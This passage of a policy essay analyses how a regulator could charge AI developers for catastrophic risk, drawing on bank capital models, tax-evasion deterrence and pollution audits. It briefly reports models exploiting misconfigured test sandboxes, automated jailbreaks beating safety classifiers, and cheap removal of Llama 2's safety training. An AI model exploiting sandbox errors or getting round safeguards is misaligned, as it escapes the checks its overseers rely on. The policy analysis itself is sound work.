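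inherent charge × [h + (1 − h) × f].

This is the shared-fault formula with h in place of c. A 5 percent discount on every credit is therefore the same as assuming a 5 percent chance that all safeguards fail together. The discount also preserves most of the incentive to improve. If a developer with a $1 billion inherent charge raised its tested protection from 99 to 99.9 percent, it would save $9 million without the discount and about $8.6 million with it. If the credit were instead capped at 95 percent, the developer would save nothing from the same improvement.

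Bank regulators can set standard discounts because they have decades of market prices. Nuclear regulators had no comparable record for portable backup equipment. In 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, disabling emergency diesel generators or the equipment that connected them and leaving one working generator for six reactors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then ordered American plants to prepare for a loss of all their normal power. The plants' owners bought portable pumps and generators, which they wanted to count in their probabilistic risk assessments.

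In 2017, the commission's staff objected that little data existed on how often portable equipment fails. Existing methods for estimating human error also did not cover tasks such as hauling a generator across a damaged site and connecting it. The staff allowed credit where a plant could justify its figures, and updated their position in 2022 after the industry collected failure data.

AI safeguards are more like the portable generators than the shares, because they have a short record and depend on people configuring them correctly. A regulator would have to start with a discount chosen by judgment and let developers reduce it by producing evidence about shared faults.

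### Rules for earning a credit

A safeguard should earn credit for what it does in the live system, with a successful laboratory test as only the first step. Daily tests of each route to the model, using a harmless message that the classifiers are supposed to block, would probably have exposed Anthropic's gap within a day. Tests should also cover the whole process, including what happens after an alarm. Mowshowitz describes a second stage in Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's AI use that cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185. In two cases it also discarded most of the true alarms, so a credit based on the first stage alone would have been far too high.

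A developer should have to list every route to its model, including contractors, employees, cloud resellers and its own tests. Any route without working safeguards should count at its inherent risk. Tests belong on the list because the sandboxes they run in, which are meant to wall the model off, can be set up wrongly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company found no case of a model breaking out of a sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources, but it did find several misconfigured sandboxes, and models had made use of the errors.

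The allowances add up quickly. Here is what they do to the $1 billion inherent charge, with invented probabilities and separate causes, so that nothing counts twice:

| What the regulator allows for | Risk remaining | Charge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three independent layers that each stop 90% | 0.1% | $1 million |
| Also a 5% chance of a shared fault | 5.1% | $51 million |
| Also 2% of attackers using an unprotected route | 7.0% | $70 million |
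| Also a 1% chance of stolen weights | 7.9% | $79 million |

The layers the developer would advertise account for about $1 million of the final bill. Nearly all the rest comes from faults that ordinary chatbot red teaming does not test for.

Credits should also expire unless the developer renews them. When Anthropic introduced its classifiers in May 2025, it warned that the effectiveness of its safeguards might change, and the automated jailbreaks of the following February show why. A law could give full credit for a test for three months, then reduce the credit to zero over the next three. In the example, a developer halfway through the second period would owe $540 million instead of $79 million, so it would have a strong reason to test again. The length of the full period is a matter of judgment, but it should be no longer than attackers usually take to find new methods. If someone discovers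 a gap in the safeguards, the credit for that route should stop at once. Any additional charge for earlier months would be a retrospective adjustment.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control of most of its safeguards. Users who run the model on their own computers can leave out the classifiers, and the developer has no accounts to ban. Refusal training stays in the weights, but users can remove it with a little more training. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model with one graphics processor and less than $200.

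Clymer and colleagues argue that safeguards will stay in place partly because nobody outside the developer is likely to be both able and motivated to remove them. This is wrong for models with downloadable weights, so safeguards that users can remove should earn little or no credit. The developer could still lower its charge by making the model itself less dangerous. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of a model's training data, and the model did not readily regain the missing knowledge even after substantial later training on such text. It could still use dangerous information that a user put into the prompt. Such filtering lowers inherent risk and should count in the estimate of that risk, once testers have tried to restore the missing knowledge.

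Publishers of open models can also argue that their models help defenders, for example by finding software flaws before criminals do. Clymer and colleagues leave this argument out of their safety case, but they show how it would fit into the calculation, where better defenses reduce either the chance that an attack succeeds or the damage it does. But better defenses reduce the risk from every developer's models, including those of developers that contributed nothing. A government that wants to pay for stronger defenses could target the money more accurately with a grant than with a discount on one company's charge.

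### Safeguards without a record

Strict rules could discourage developers from inventing better safeguards. Suppose a new safeguard costs $20 million a year and would cut the $79 million charge to $40 million. If the regulator gives full credit immediately, the developer gains $19 million a year. If the regulator wants two years of operating evidence first, the developer spends $40 million before it saves anything, and it may have retired the model by then. It will probably keep buying safeguards that already have an operating record, even if attackers have learned to beat them. Clymer and colleagues similarly worry that overly conservative evaluations would "cry wolf" and burden AI companies unnecessarily.

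The objection is a good reason to allow provisional credit. If the regulator granted half the expected reduction during a one-year trial, the developer would save $19.5 million, almost enough to pay for the safeguard. In return, the developer would have to let outsiders attack the safeguard and give the regulator the results. This evidence should also count for later models that use the same safeguard, after a shorter retest, so that developers don't have to start over with each release.

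The government would then lose at most $19.5 million in revenue from a mistake, as long as the older safeguards kept running. A developer that replaced them with the new one should immediately lose the credit for them, because an untested safeguard would then be the only protection against the whole $1 billion risk.

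## What happened when banks' charges rested on their own risk models

A developer that pays according to its own estimates has a reason to make them low. Large banks have been in this position since 2007, when an international agreement called Basel II let them calculate regulatory requirements from their own probability estimates. Researchers have since compared many of those estimates with what happened.

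Banks must hold capital, money from their shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Banks usually find capital more expensive than borrowing, so requiring more capital for a risky loan works much like a charge on that loan. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares the principle to taxing polluters.

### From a probability to a capital requirement

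For a loan, the basic calculation is

capital = loan × risk weight × 8%.

Under the standardized approach, a loan to a company without a credit rating has a risk weight of 100 percent, so a €100 million loan needs €8 million of capital. A bank allowed to use internal models estimates the probability that the borrower will default within a year, and a Basel formula converts this estimate into a risk weight. At 0.38 percent, the median probability in Behn and colleagues' German data, the risk weight is about 65 percent and the bank needs €5.2 million. If the right probability was 0.49 percent, the bank should have held about €5.9 million. The formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so the same small cut in the estimate reduces required capital most when the estimate is already very low.

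For trading, a bank estimates its value at risk, a loss that it should exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. In the years that researchers have studied, the requirement was roughly

capital = multiplier × value at risk over ten days.

The multiplier ranged from 3 to 4. A bank with a one-day value at risk of $100 million would multiply it by the square root of ten to get a ten-day figure of $316 million. At the lowest multiplier, it would need about $950 million of capital. Understating the risk by a fifth would lower that requirement by about $190 million.

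### Loans in Germany

Behn and colleagues studied the 45 German banks that adopted internal models for loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans whose capital depended on its estimates and others whose capital did not. It estimated default probabilities for both. The figures cover 2008 to 2012:

| | Capital depends on the estimate | Capital does not |
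| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly loan observations | 237,985 | 59,000 |
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.76% | 2.62% |
| Share that defaulted within a year | 2.59% | 2.17% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

In the first group, the banks' estimates implied about 4,200 defaults, but there were about 6,200. The estimates were too low in all five years, which included both a downturn and a recovery. In the second group, the estimates were slightly too high.

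The two groups contained different borrowers, so the economists also compared estimates for the same company in the same year. A bank's estimate was 22 to 29 percent lower when the bank's required capital depended on that estimate. The banks also charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests that they knew about the risk. Interest rates were available for only a small part of the sample, and supervisors did not see them. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent.

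Banks understated default rates most on new loans, rather than simply lowering their estimates for old loans once a model was approved, which supervisors would have noticed. In 2009, banks' estimates understated default rates by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. One likely way this happened is through the judgments that go into a model, such as how well a company is managed, since a loan officer can leave out bad news of this kind without changing the approved formula.

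### Different estimates for the same borrower

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, looked for bias in banks' risk estimates without waiting for defaults. Several banks often share one large loan, and US regulators collect each bank's estimate of the borrower's default probability. The economists compared the estimates of 15 banks on 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013. One bank's estimates averaged 25 percent below the median for the same loans, and another's averaged 69 percent above it.

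Some of the difference between banks' estimates is honest disagreement. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues found in *Banking on Disagreement* that lenders' estimates differ more for larger loans and larger groups of lenders. But honest disagreement should not depend on how badly a bank needs capital, and Plosser and Santos found that banks with less capital estimated lower default probabilities. These estimates were on average 0.07 percentage points lower for each percentage point by which a bank's capital ratio was lower. The gap between weakly and strongly capitalized banks could reach a full percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by a third. The pattern also appeared when they compared each bank with itself at different times, so consistently optimistic banks can't be the whole explanation. It was stronger for private companies, which outsiders know less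 about.

The comparison shows which banks reported less risk than their peers, but not which banks' estimates were accurate. If all 15 had understated a borrower's risk equally, the comparison would not have revealed it.

### Trading losses when capital was scarce

Trading provides a quicker test, because a bank learns every day whether its losses exceeded its value at risk. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher figure, but its losses should not exceed that figure more often. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted these breaches at 16 large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013.

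Banks averaged 0.54 breaches a quarter, close to the roughly 0.63 expected from an accurate model, so an auditor who looked only at the average would have found nothing wrong. But the rate was 0.09 a quarter from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 after that. Because the financial crisis surprised everyone, the economists compared banks within the same quarter. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter. Under some simplifying assumptions, that corresponds to understating value at risk by about 20 percent. In the last quarter of 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same difference in equity was associated with 4.35 more breaches.

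Weak banks might have had worse models. To test this, Begley and colleagues used the rule that a bank with five or more breaches in a year faces extra scrutiny and a higher multiplier. Banks with four to eight breaches in the past three quarters would probably face these penalties anyway, so they had less to lose from another breach. They averaged 2.38 breaches in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer. This is suggestive, but the first group had only 24 observations and past breaches can be a sign of a bad model, so the link with equity is better evidence.

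### Understating risk without lying

In all these cases, a bank weighs a certain saving now against a possible cost later. Understating risk pays if

saving now > chance of discovery × cost if discovered.

A bank that is short of capital values the immediate saving from understating its risk more, which explains why estimates were least reliable when they mattered most to the financial system. A developer short of cash would be in the same position. It would also be much less likely than a bank to be caught, because a catastrophe may never happen. If one does, the developer may be unable to pay, so most of the deterrent would have to come from audits and fines.

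Estimates can come out low without anyone lying, and Behn and colleagues explicitly do not accuse the banks of fraud. When several methods are defensible, a payer can choose the one that gives the lowest result. For example, if a developer's charge had depended on how much its AI research had sped up, it could have defended the lowest of METR's estimates for Anthropic, 1.1, over the highest, 2.9, without saying anything false.

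Selection can create a bias even if every estimate is honest. Behn and colleagues raise the possibility that a bank wins more business from borrowers whose risk its model underestimates, because it can offer them better terms. A charge on AI could create a similar bias. Suppose a developer has ten models that each pose a risk of 10 in a million. Its honest but imprecise estimates are 5 in a million for half of them and 15 in a million for the rest. If the charge makes only the five with the lower estimates worth releasing, the developer pays half of what it should for every model it releases. The regulator could reduce this bias by requiring a second, independent estimate after the developer has decided what to release.

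### Approval, backtesting and a floor

Regulators' first protection was to approve models before banks could use them. German banks had to show that they had used a model internally for at least three years, and then had to check it against actual defaults every year. The approved models still understated risk. Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and supervisors examined them one at a time, which left less data for judging each one. In 2017, the European Central Bank began a larger review, with more than 200 on-site examinations and around 100 staff.

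For trading models, regulators added a penalty for bad predictions. In backtesting, a bank compares its model's value at risk, a predicted limit on the day's loss, with both its actual loss and the loss it would have made on unchanged positions. It counts a breach if either loss exceeds the limit. The number of breaches in 250 trading days determines the multiplier used to set the bank's capital charge. Under the Basel Committee's current rules, the multiplier is 1.50 for up to four breaches, then rises in steps from 1.70 for five to 2.00 for ten or more. These multipliers are lower than the old ones because they apply to a different measure of loss. Regulators can also forbid a bank to use its model.

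To see how strong the penalty is, suppose that trading losses follow a bell curve and that a bank understates both its value at risk and its capital figure by the same percentage:

| Understatement | Expected breaches a year | Multiplier | Capital, compared with an honest bank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.5 | 1.50 | 100% |
| 10% | 4.5 | 1.50 or 1.70 | 90% or 102% |
| 20% | 8 | 1.88 | 100% |
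| 40% | 20 | 2.00 | 80% |

If a bank understates its risk by 20 percent, the higher multiplier cancels the saving from then on, but the bank keeps what it saved before the breaches accumulated. The multiplier stops at 2.00, so a bank that understates its risk by more than 25 percent still saves money after the maximum increase, unless the regulator withdraws permission for the model. The penalty also falls on some honest banks, because an accurate model has about an 11 percent chance of five or more breaches in a year.

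The third repair does not depend on finding out whether a model is wrong. In 2017, the Basel Committee agreed on an output floor. The bank adds up its risk-weighted assets, the sum of its loans and other assets multiplied by their risk weights, and must use

the larger of the modeled total and 72.5% of the standardized total.

Suppose a bank's standardized total is €100 billion. If its models give €60 billion, it must use €72.5 billion, and its minimum capital rises from €4.8 billion to €5.8 billion. Lowering the modeled total further would not reduce that minimum. If honest modeling gave €90 billion, the bank could still reduce its minimum capital by understating the total, but only until the total reached €72.5 billion. The 2017 reforms also set minimum values for the default probabilities used in the models.

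A drawback of the floor is that a bank whose models produce a requirement below it can't reduce its actual requirement by replacing risky loans with safer ones in the same standardized class.

### Where the floor stands in 2026

The Basel Committee's timetable starts the floor at 50 percent in 2023 and raises it to 72.5 percent in 2028, but countries have diverged from it. Canada adopted the reforms in 2023 and had used similar floors since 2008, according to the *Basel III Capital Floor Technical Note* from OSFI, the country's bank regulator. *UK banks face divergent Basel 3.1 capital outcomes* (Mok, 2026) reports that UK banks expect differing effects from the UK version of the rules.

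Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) report in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that US agencies proposed new capital rules in March 2026 without setting a deadline for them. Wilkes (2026) explains in *Europe’s next chore* that the US rejection of the output floor leaves the European Union with difficult decisions about its own.

The EU's output floor will take full effect only by 2033. *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* (Walker, 2025) put the average increase in risk charges at 8 percent. France's bank regulator wants permanent relief, but supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands oppose it, according to *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor* (Wilkes, 2026). Among the options compared in *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026), making the existing temporary relief permanent would give banks the largest reduction by 2033.

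*Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms* (Alexander, December 1, 2026) reports the regulator's argument that model reviews and repairs have already dealt with unjustified differences between banks. That may be true, but the data in the three main studies end by 2013, before the European Central Bank's review, so they cannot show how accurate the repaired models are. The argument also comes from an authority that is campaigning for a weaker floor. A floor for AI developers would probably attract the same kind of lobbying, since it would be the one part of the charge that they could not reduce by producing a lower risk estimate.

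### The case for internal models

The first Basel rules, from 1988, sorted assets into a few broad classes and applied one risk weight to each, without using banks' internal models. Critics soon objected that this encouraged banks to hold the riskiest assets in each class, because those earned more and needed no extra capital. For example, loans to two companies with default probabilities of 0.1 and 5 percent could both have a weight of 100 percent.

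Behn and colleagues' results show how much information internal models add, even when they are biased. The economists split the loans into four equal groups by estimated default probability:

| Group | Actual defaults compared with the estimate | Capital per €100 of unsecured loan, from the estimate | Capital from actual defaults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest estimates | about 9 times | €1.90 | €6.10 |
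| Second | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| Third | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Highest estimates | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

A flat rule would require €8 for every loan, too much for the first group and far too little for the last. The banks ranked the groups correctly but set most of the levels too low. Regulators could have kept the ranking and corrected the levels, for example by multiplying each group's estimates by its past error. Banks would eventually adapt to the correction, and Behn and colleagues doubt that models run by supervisors would avoid this problem. They suggest that simpler rules might work better, but do not calculate whether the overall benefits of internal models, such as more lending, outweigh the harm.

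### What carries over to AI

Correcting the levels requires a record of outcomes, which AI regulators lack. A trading model is tested 250 times a year, and an accurate one should fail 2.5 of those tests on average. With 20 AI models in service, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe per year, a regulator would wait an average of 12,500 years for the same number of catastrophes. A regulator could instead use near misses to backtest predictions about the steps toward a catastrophe.

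The German evidence suggests that approving the developer's method in advance would not be enough. Banks had years of default data for their models and still understated risk through their judgments about new loans. An AI risk estimate contains many more such judgments. For instance, a regulator might approve a sound formula for the effect of safeguards but still have to accept the developer's guess about how long attackers would keep trying.

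Plosser and Santos's comparison is more useful, because it requires no catastrophes. A regulator could have several evaluators estimate the risk of the same AI model and look for those whose estimates are regularly lower than the others', especially when their clients are short of money. The evaluators would have to work separately. Plosser and Santos warn that banks that know they will be compared may report what they expect the others to report.

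A floor would also work without a record of disasters, as long as the regulator can set a standard charge by some simpler rule. But a floor of 72.5 percent of that charge would be too high for AI if developers' risk estimates were meant to have much effect on what they pay. A bank's modeled and standardized figures usually differ by tens of percent, whereas estimates of AI risk differ by factors of a hundred or more. Suppose the standard charge for a model is $1 billion. A developer with good evidence that its charge should be $10 million would still pay $725 million. Lowering the floor to 10 percent would cut that to $100 million, but it would also let a developer that should pay $1 billion save up to $900 million by understating its risk. A regulator should probably start with a high floor and lower it only as outside evaluators confirm developers' estimates.

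AI developers also have a reason to exaggerate how powerful their models are, because doing so can attract customers, investors and staff. A bank gains nothing by telling the public that its borrowers are likely to default. This difference could make developers less likely than banks to understate inherent risk, particularly from skills that are useful to both customers and attackers, such as finding software flaws. It would do little to stop developers from overstating their safeguards, since they can advertise both a powerful model and excellent protection. It also does not help with skills that customers do not pay for, such as making pathogens.

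A regulator can use developers' advertising as evidence of what they believe about their models, as Behn and colleagues used the interest rates banks charged as evidence of what the banks believed about their loans. A developer that tells investors its model can replace a team of expert hackers should have to explain why its risk estimate assumes that the model gives attackers only a little help. Developers might tone down their advertising once such claims raised their charges, which would make it less useful as evidence.

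## Audit rates and penalties for self-declared risk

A developer whose charge depends on its own risk estimate is in much the same position as a taxpayer filling in a return. Both know more than the authorities do, save money by declaring less, and may never be caught. Economists have modeled the taxpayer's choice since 1972, when Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo described tax evasion as a gamble.

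### When understating pays

In Allingham and Sandmo's model, a taxpayer has an income W and declares X. The tax rate is θ, the chance of an audit is p, and an audit always reveals the true income. The taxpayer then pays a higher rate, π, on whatever was hidden. The taxpayer chooses X to maximize

(1 − p) × U(W − θX) + p × U(W − θX − π(W − X)),

where U measures how much the taxpayer values a given amount of money. Each hidden dollar saves θ if there is no audit and costs an extra π − θ if there is one. Hiding the first dollar therefore pays if

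(1 − p) × θ > p × (π − θ).

A taxpayer who dislikes risk will hide less than one who doesn't, but will still hide something whenever this condition holds.

The same reasoning applies to a charge on risk. Let S be the charge that a developer saves by understating its risk, q the chance that the regulator detects the understatement and proves it, and F the fine on top of the charge owed. Understating pays if

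(1 − q) × S > q × F.

Suppose a developer owes $500 million and declares $50 million, so that S is $450 million. If q is 10 percent, the fine must exceed $4.05 billion before honesty becomes cheaper. The necessary fine falls quickly as detection improves:

| Chance of detection and proof | Fine needed, as a multiple of the saving | Fine needed for a $450 million saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | $450 million |
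| 25% | 3 | $1.35 billion |
| 10% | 9 | $4.05 billion |
| 5% | 19 | $8.55 billion |
| 1% | 99 | $44.55 billion |

The chance that a regulator detects and proves an understatement is usually much lower than the audit rate. If a regulator audits every developer, spots 40 percent of understatements and proves a quarter of those in court, this chance, q, is only 10 percent.

Very large fines also bring back the judgment-proof problem. A developer with $2 billion left to lose can't pay a $4.05 billion fine, so the regulator would need at least an 18 percent chance of detection to deter it.

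Smaller fines are enough if the regulator can reopen earlier years. A regulator with a 10 percent chance of detecting understated risk each year has a 41 percent chance of detecting it at least once in five years. If one detection lets it correct and fine all five years, the fine for each year needs to be only about 1.4 times what was saved by understating the risk, instead of 9 times.

### Fines under current AI laws

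Several AI laws already punish false statements about risk, though none is designed to enforce a charge on it. SB 53, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), forbids developers of frontier models from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, imposes the same ban from January 2027. Both laws exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

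Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. It has had the power to investigate and fine these providers since August 2, 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The last column of this table shows how likely detection would have to be for each maximum fine to deter the developer that saves $450 million:

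| Law | Maximum fine | Chance of detection needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 99.8% |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 99.8%, then 99.3% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 43%, if turnover is $20 billion |

At a 10 percent chance of detection, California's attorney general would have to prove more than 4,000 separate violations to make honesty the cheaper choice. A European fine could reach $4.05 billion only if the company had a turnover of at least $135 billion. SB 53 also fines only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a smaller frontier developer can break the ban without being fined under it.

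Lawmakers in both states considered larger fines. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, SB 53's maximum fine was originally $10 million, and the exemption for good-faith statements was added later. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million. Even the original amounts would have been far too small to deter developers from understating their risk to reduce a charge of this size.

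A developer may fear a scandal more than a fine. If proof of a false declaration cut the value of a $500 billion company by 1 percent, its owners would lose $5 billion, enough to deter them at a 10 percent chance of detection. But investors would probably react this way only to clear dishonesty. They may ignore a technical dispute over an assumption, or even welcome the lower charge. A charging law should therefore set its own fines as a multiple of the unpaid charge rather than rely on the existing maximums.

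### Income that someone else reports

Most taxpayers are more honest than Allingham and Sandmo's model implies, given how rarely tax offices audit them. A Danish experiment suggests that this is largely because third parties report their income to the tax office. In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) studied more than 40,000 income tax filers. Tax officials thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

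The economists found that people evaded tax on 37 percent of the income that only they reported, but on 0.3 percent of the income that an employer, bank or other third party also reported. Third parties reported about 95 percent of all income. These figures imply that people hid roughly 2 percent of income overall, and that nearly nine tenths of the hidden amount was self-reported income. *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports evasion of between 0.2 and 0.9 percent in individual categories of third-party income. The economists concluded that Danes were mostly unable to cheat, rather than unwilling. In the deterrence condition, q is close to 100 percent when the tax office already has the employer's figure.

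Third parties could report some of the inputs to an AI risk estimate too. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, list information that developers could give governments, including the computing power used in training, the results of internal and external safety tests, and incidents, including near misses. They would have the developers do the reporting, but other organizations also have some of this information:

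| Input | Who else could report it | What they would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Cloud companies and chip sellers | How a developer uses chips it already owns |
| Test results | Evaluators and government institutes | Tests that the developer ran alone |
| Incidents | Victims, customers and security companies | Incidents inside the developer |
| Ways around safeguards | Outside red teams and operators of bug bounty programs | Methods that attackers keep secret |
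| Routes to the model | Cloud resellers and contractors' employers | The developer's internal accounts |

The third party should have no stake in the charge. Amazon and Google, for example, sell computing power to Anthropic but have also invested in it, so a regulator should compare their reports with other evidence, such as electricity use.

The Danish tax result carries over only partly, because taxable income is a sum of incomes, while a risk estimate is a product of factors. If a Dane self-reports 5 percent of their income, hiding all of that part still leaves the other 95 percent taxed. A developer whose estimate has five factors, four of them confirmed by third parties, can cut its charge by 90 percent by understating the fifth tenfold. Third-party reporting therefore has to cover the factors that could change the charge most, but nobody has records of some of these, such as how long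 attackers will keep trying.

### Auditors whom the payer does not choose

When no third party has the information, a regulator needs auditors, and auditors can have their own reasons to understate. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to get yearly pollution audits from private companies. Plants chose and paid their auditors, who could lose a customer by reporting high emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement for two years. According to 3ie, an organization that supports evaluations of development programs, the sample was 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, of which 233 were in the new system. For those plants, the researchers changed four things:

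- they assigned auditors to plants at random;
- they paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool;
- independent agencies repeated a random sample of the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors received a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true emissions were usually higher. They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Plants responded to the more accurate audits by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations.

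The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it doesn't show which mattered most. All four would be possible for AI. For example, a regulator could pay evaluators from a levy on developers, assign them to developers at random, and have a second team rerun some of the tests.

The regulator should be careful about what it pays auditors for. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which private regulators check AI companies for unsafe behavior. Each private regulator decides whether to invest in good detection, and the companies see this before deciding whether to be safe. If the government pays only for violations caught, a private regulator good enough to deter every violation earns nothing, so it has no reason to invest. The paper found that it works better to pay private regulators unless the government discovers that they missed a violation they should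 have caught. This requires the government to do some checking of its own, as the independent agencies did in Gujarat. The finding comes from simulations of 50 regulators and 50 companies, so it is weaker evidence than the Gujarat field experiment.

The European Union already has rules for choosing evaluators independently. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. The Commission must consider their ownership ties and any contracts with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object that an expert lacks independence but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the model's weights, and can require the developer to switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators tested.

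These rules would give an auditor of risk estimates much of what METR lacks. But they don't set how often the Commission should evaluate each model or require a second team to check the first team's work.

### Proving that a probability is false

In Gujarat, a second team could put its own instrument in the same chimney, but no instrument measures the probability of a catastrophe. Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence of whether a declared risk of 1 in a million was too low. Even a catastrophe would not strictly disprove that figure, because events with that probability sometimes happen.

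An auditor can, however, check how the developer arrived at the probability. There are at least four things to look for:

- a false input, such as a test score that doesn't match the logs;
- a departure from the method that the developer had agreed to use;
- an omission, such as a failed safeguard or a dangerous test result that the developer knew about;
- a contradiction, such as a higher estimate that the developer gave its board or its insurer.

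US securities law deals with a similar problem when companies publish opinions. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. A company can still be liable if it didn't hold the opinion, or if it misled investors by leaving out facts about the basis for the opinion. The court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A developer that calls its risk "very low" without having run the obvious tests seems comparable, although courts don't have to interpret SB 53 the same way.

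A wrong estimate can be an honest error, the result of optimism, or fraud. A regulator would need internal records to tell them apart:

| | Example | Records that would support this explanation | Reasonable consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error | A software bug drops a tenth of the test results | Version history showing the bug, and no sign that anyone noticed it | The unpaid charge with interest |
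| Optimism | Staff sincerely choose the most favorable of several defensible assumptions | Drafts and discussions that give reasons, and the same assumptions in internal planning | The unpaid charge, and a fine if the choice was unreasonable |
| Fraud | Managers declare a figure that they believe is too low | A higher private estimate, instructions to change results, or deleted logs | The unpaid charge and a multiple of it as a fine |

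A bug that staff found in March but didn't report until December would start as an error and become fraud, so the auditor also needs to know who knew what and when.

Optimism will probably be the most common problem, as it may have been at the German banks. Suppose a developer runs ten analyses whose results typically differ from the median by a factor of three (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). The lowest result will on average be about a fifth of the median. If the developer reports only that one, its declaration can understate the risk even if every number in it is accurate.

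To catch this, the regulator could require developers to file their method before running the tests and to keep the results of every analysis, including those they don't use. Current law requires less. SB 53 requires a developer to keep for five years any information it redacts from a published document, but that doesn't cover an analysis that was never in the document.

Employees may know about the missing analyses. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents when they report their employer to the attorney general with reasonable cause to believe it has broken the law. This includes reporting a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, since such a statement can break the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. A government could also pay informants, as some tax offices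 do.

Even with all these records, some judgments will be impossible to prove wrong. For those, q is close to zero and no fine is large enough to deter a false report. If a regulator audits test scores strictly but accepts developers' guesses about attackers' persistence, developers will report their scores honestly and lower their guesses.

The best solution may be for the regulator, not developers, to make such judgments. The regulator would publish standard values for the number of attackers, their persistence and the damage they could do, and developers would declare only facts that an auditor can check, such as test results and which routes have working safeguards. The standard values could be badly wrong, but they would be wrong in the same way for every developer, so the government could correct for the error by changing the rate. Developers should still be able to argue for different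 values, provided they do so in public and any change also applies to their competitors.

### Whom to audit when there are only a few payers

A low declaration can hide a larger unpaid charge than a high one, so it deserves more scrutiny. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study an authority that announces how often it will audit each possible declaration. The people making declarations then respond in their own interest, and if they have several ways of doing so, they choose the one that is worst for the authority. In the model, a false declaration is worth

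payment received − chance of audit × penalty.

The authority can choose audit rates that make tempting lies equally unattractive, so that nobody gains by switching from one to another. For a risk charge, this means auditing low declarations more often. Suppose that the highest possible charge is $500 million, the fine is $1.5 billion, and an audit proves half of all understatements:

| Declared charge | Most that it could hide | Chance of detection needed | Audit rate needed |
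| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500 million | nothing | 0% | 0% |
| $400 million | $100 million | 6% | 13% |
| $250 million | $250 million | 14% | 29% |
| $50 million | $450 million | 23% | 46% |

The drawback is that the safest developers would face the most audits. The regulator should therefore pay for audits from the general levy, so that an honest developer with a low risk doesn't lose part of its saving to audit costs.

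According to one result in the paper, if the penalty depends only on what someone declared, the auditor only has to show that the declaration is inconsistent with the true value, not find that value. This is encouraging for AI, because a regulator could fine a developer for a declaration that is inconsistent with the developer's own test logs, without first establishing the right probability. Recovering the unpaid charge is harder, because someone would still need to estimate what the developer should have declared.

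When audits are expensive, the authority in the model may do best financially by letting some people lie, specifically those who would receive the least by being honest. Under a charge on risk, these are the developers that owe the most. A regulator that weighed audit costs only against revenue might therefore tolerate false declarations from the most dangerous developers.

Das and colleagues also found that, under certain assumptions, an authority gains nothing by waiting to see everyone's declarations before setting its audit rates. But they assume so many people that one declaration doesn't noticeably change the overall pattern. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and if one of five declares a tenth of what the other four do, the regulator learns something it should use in setting audit rates.

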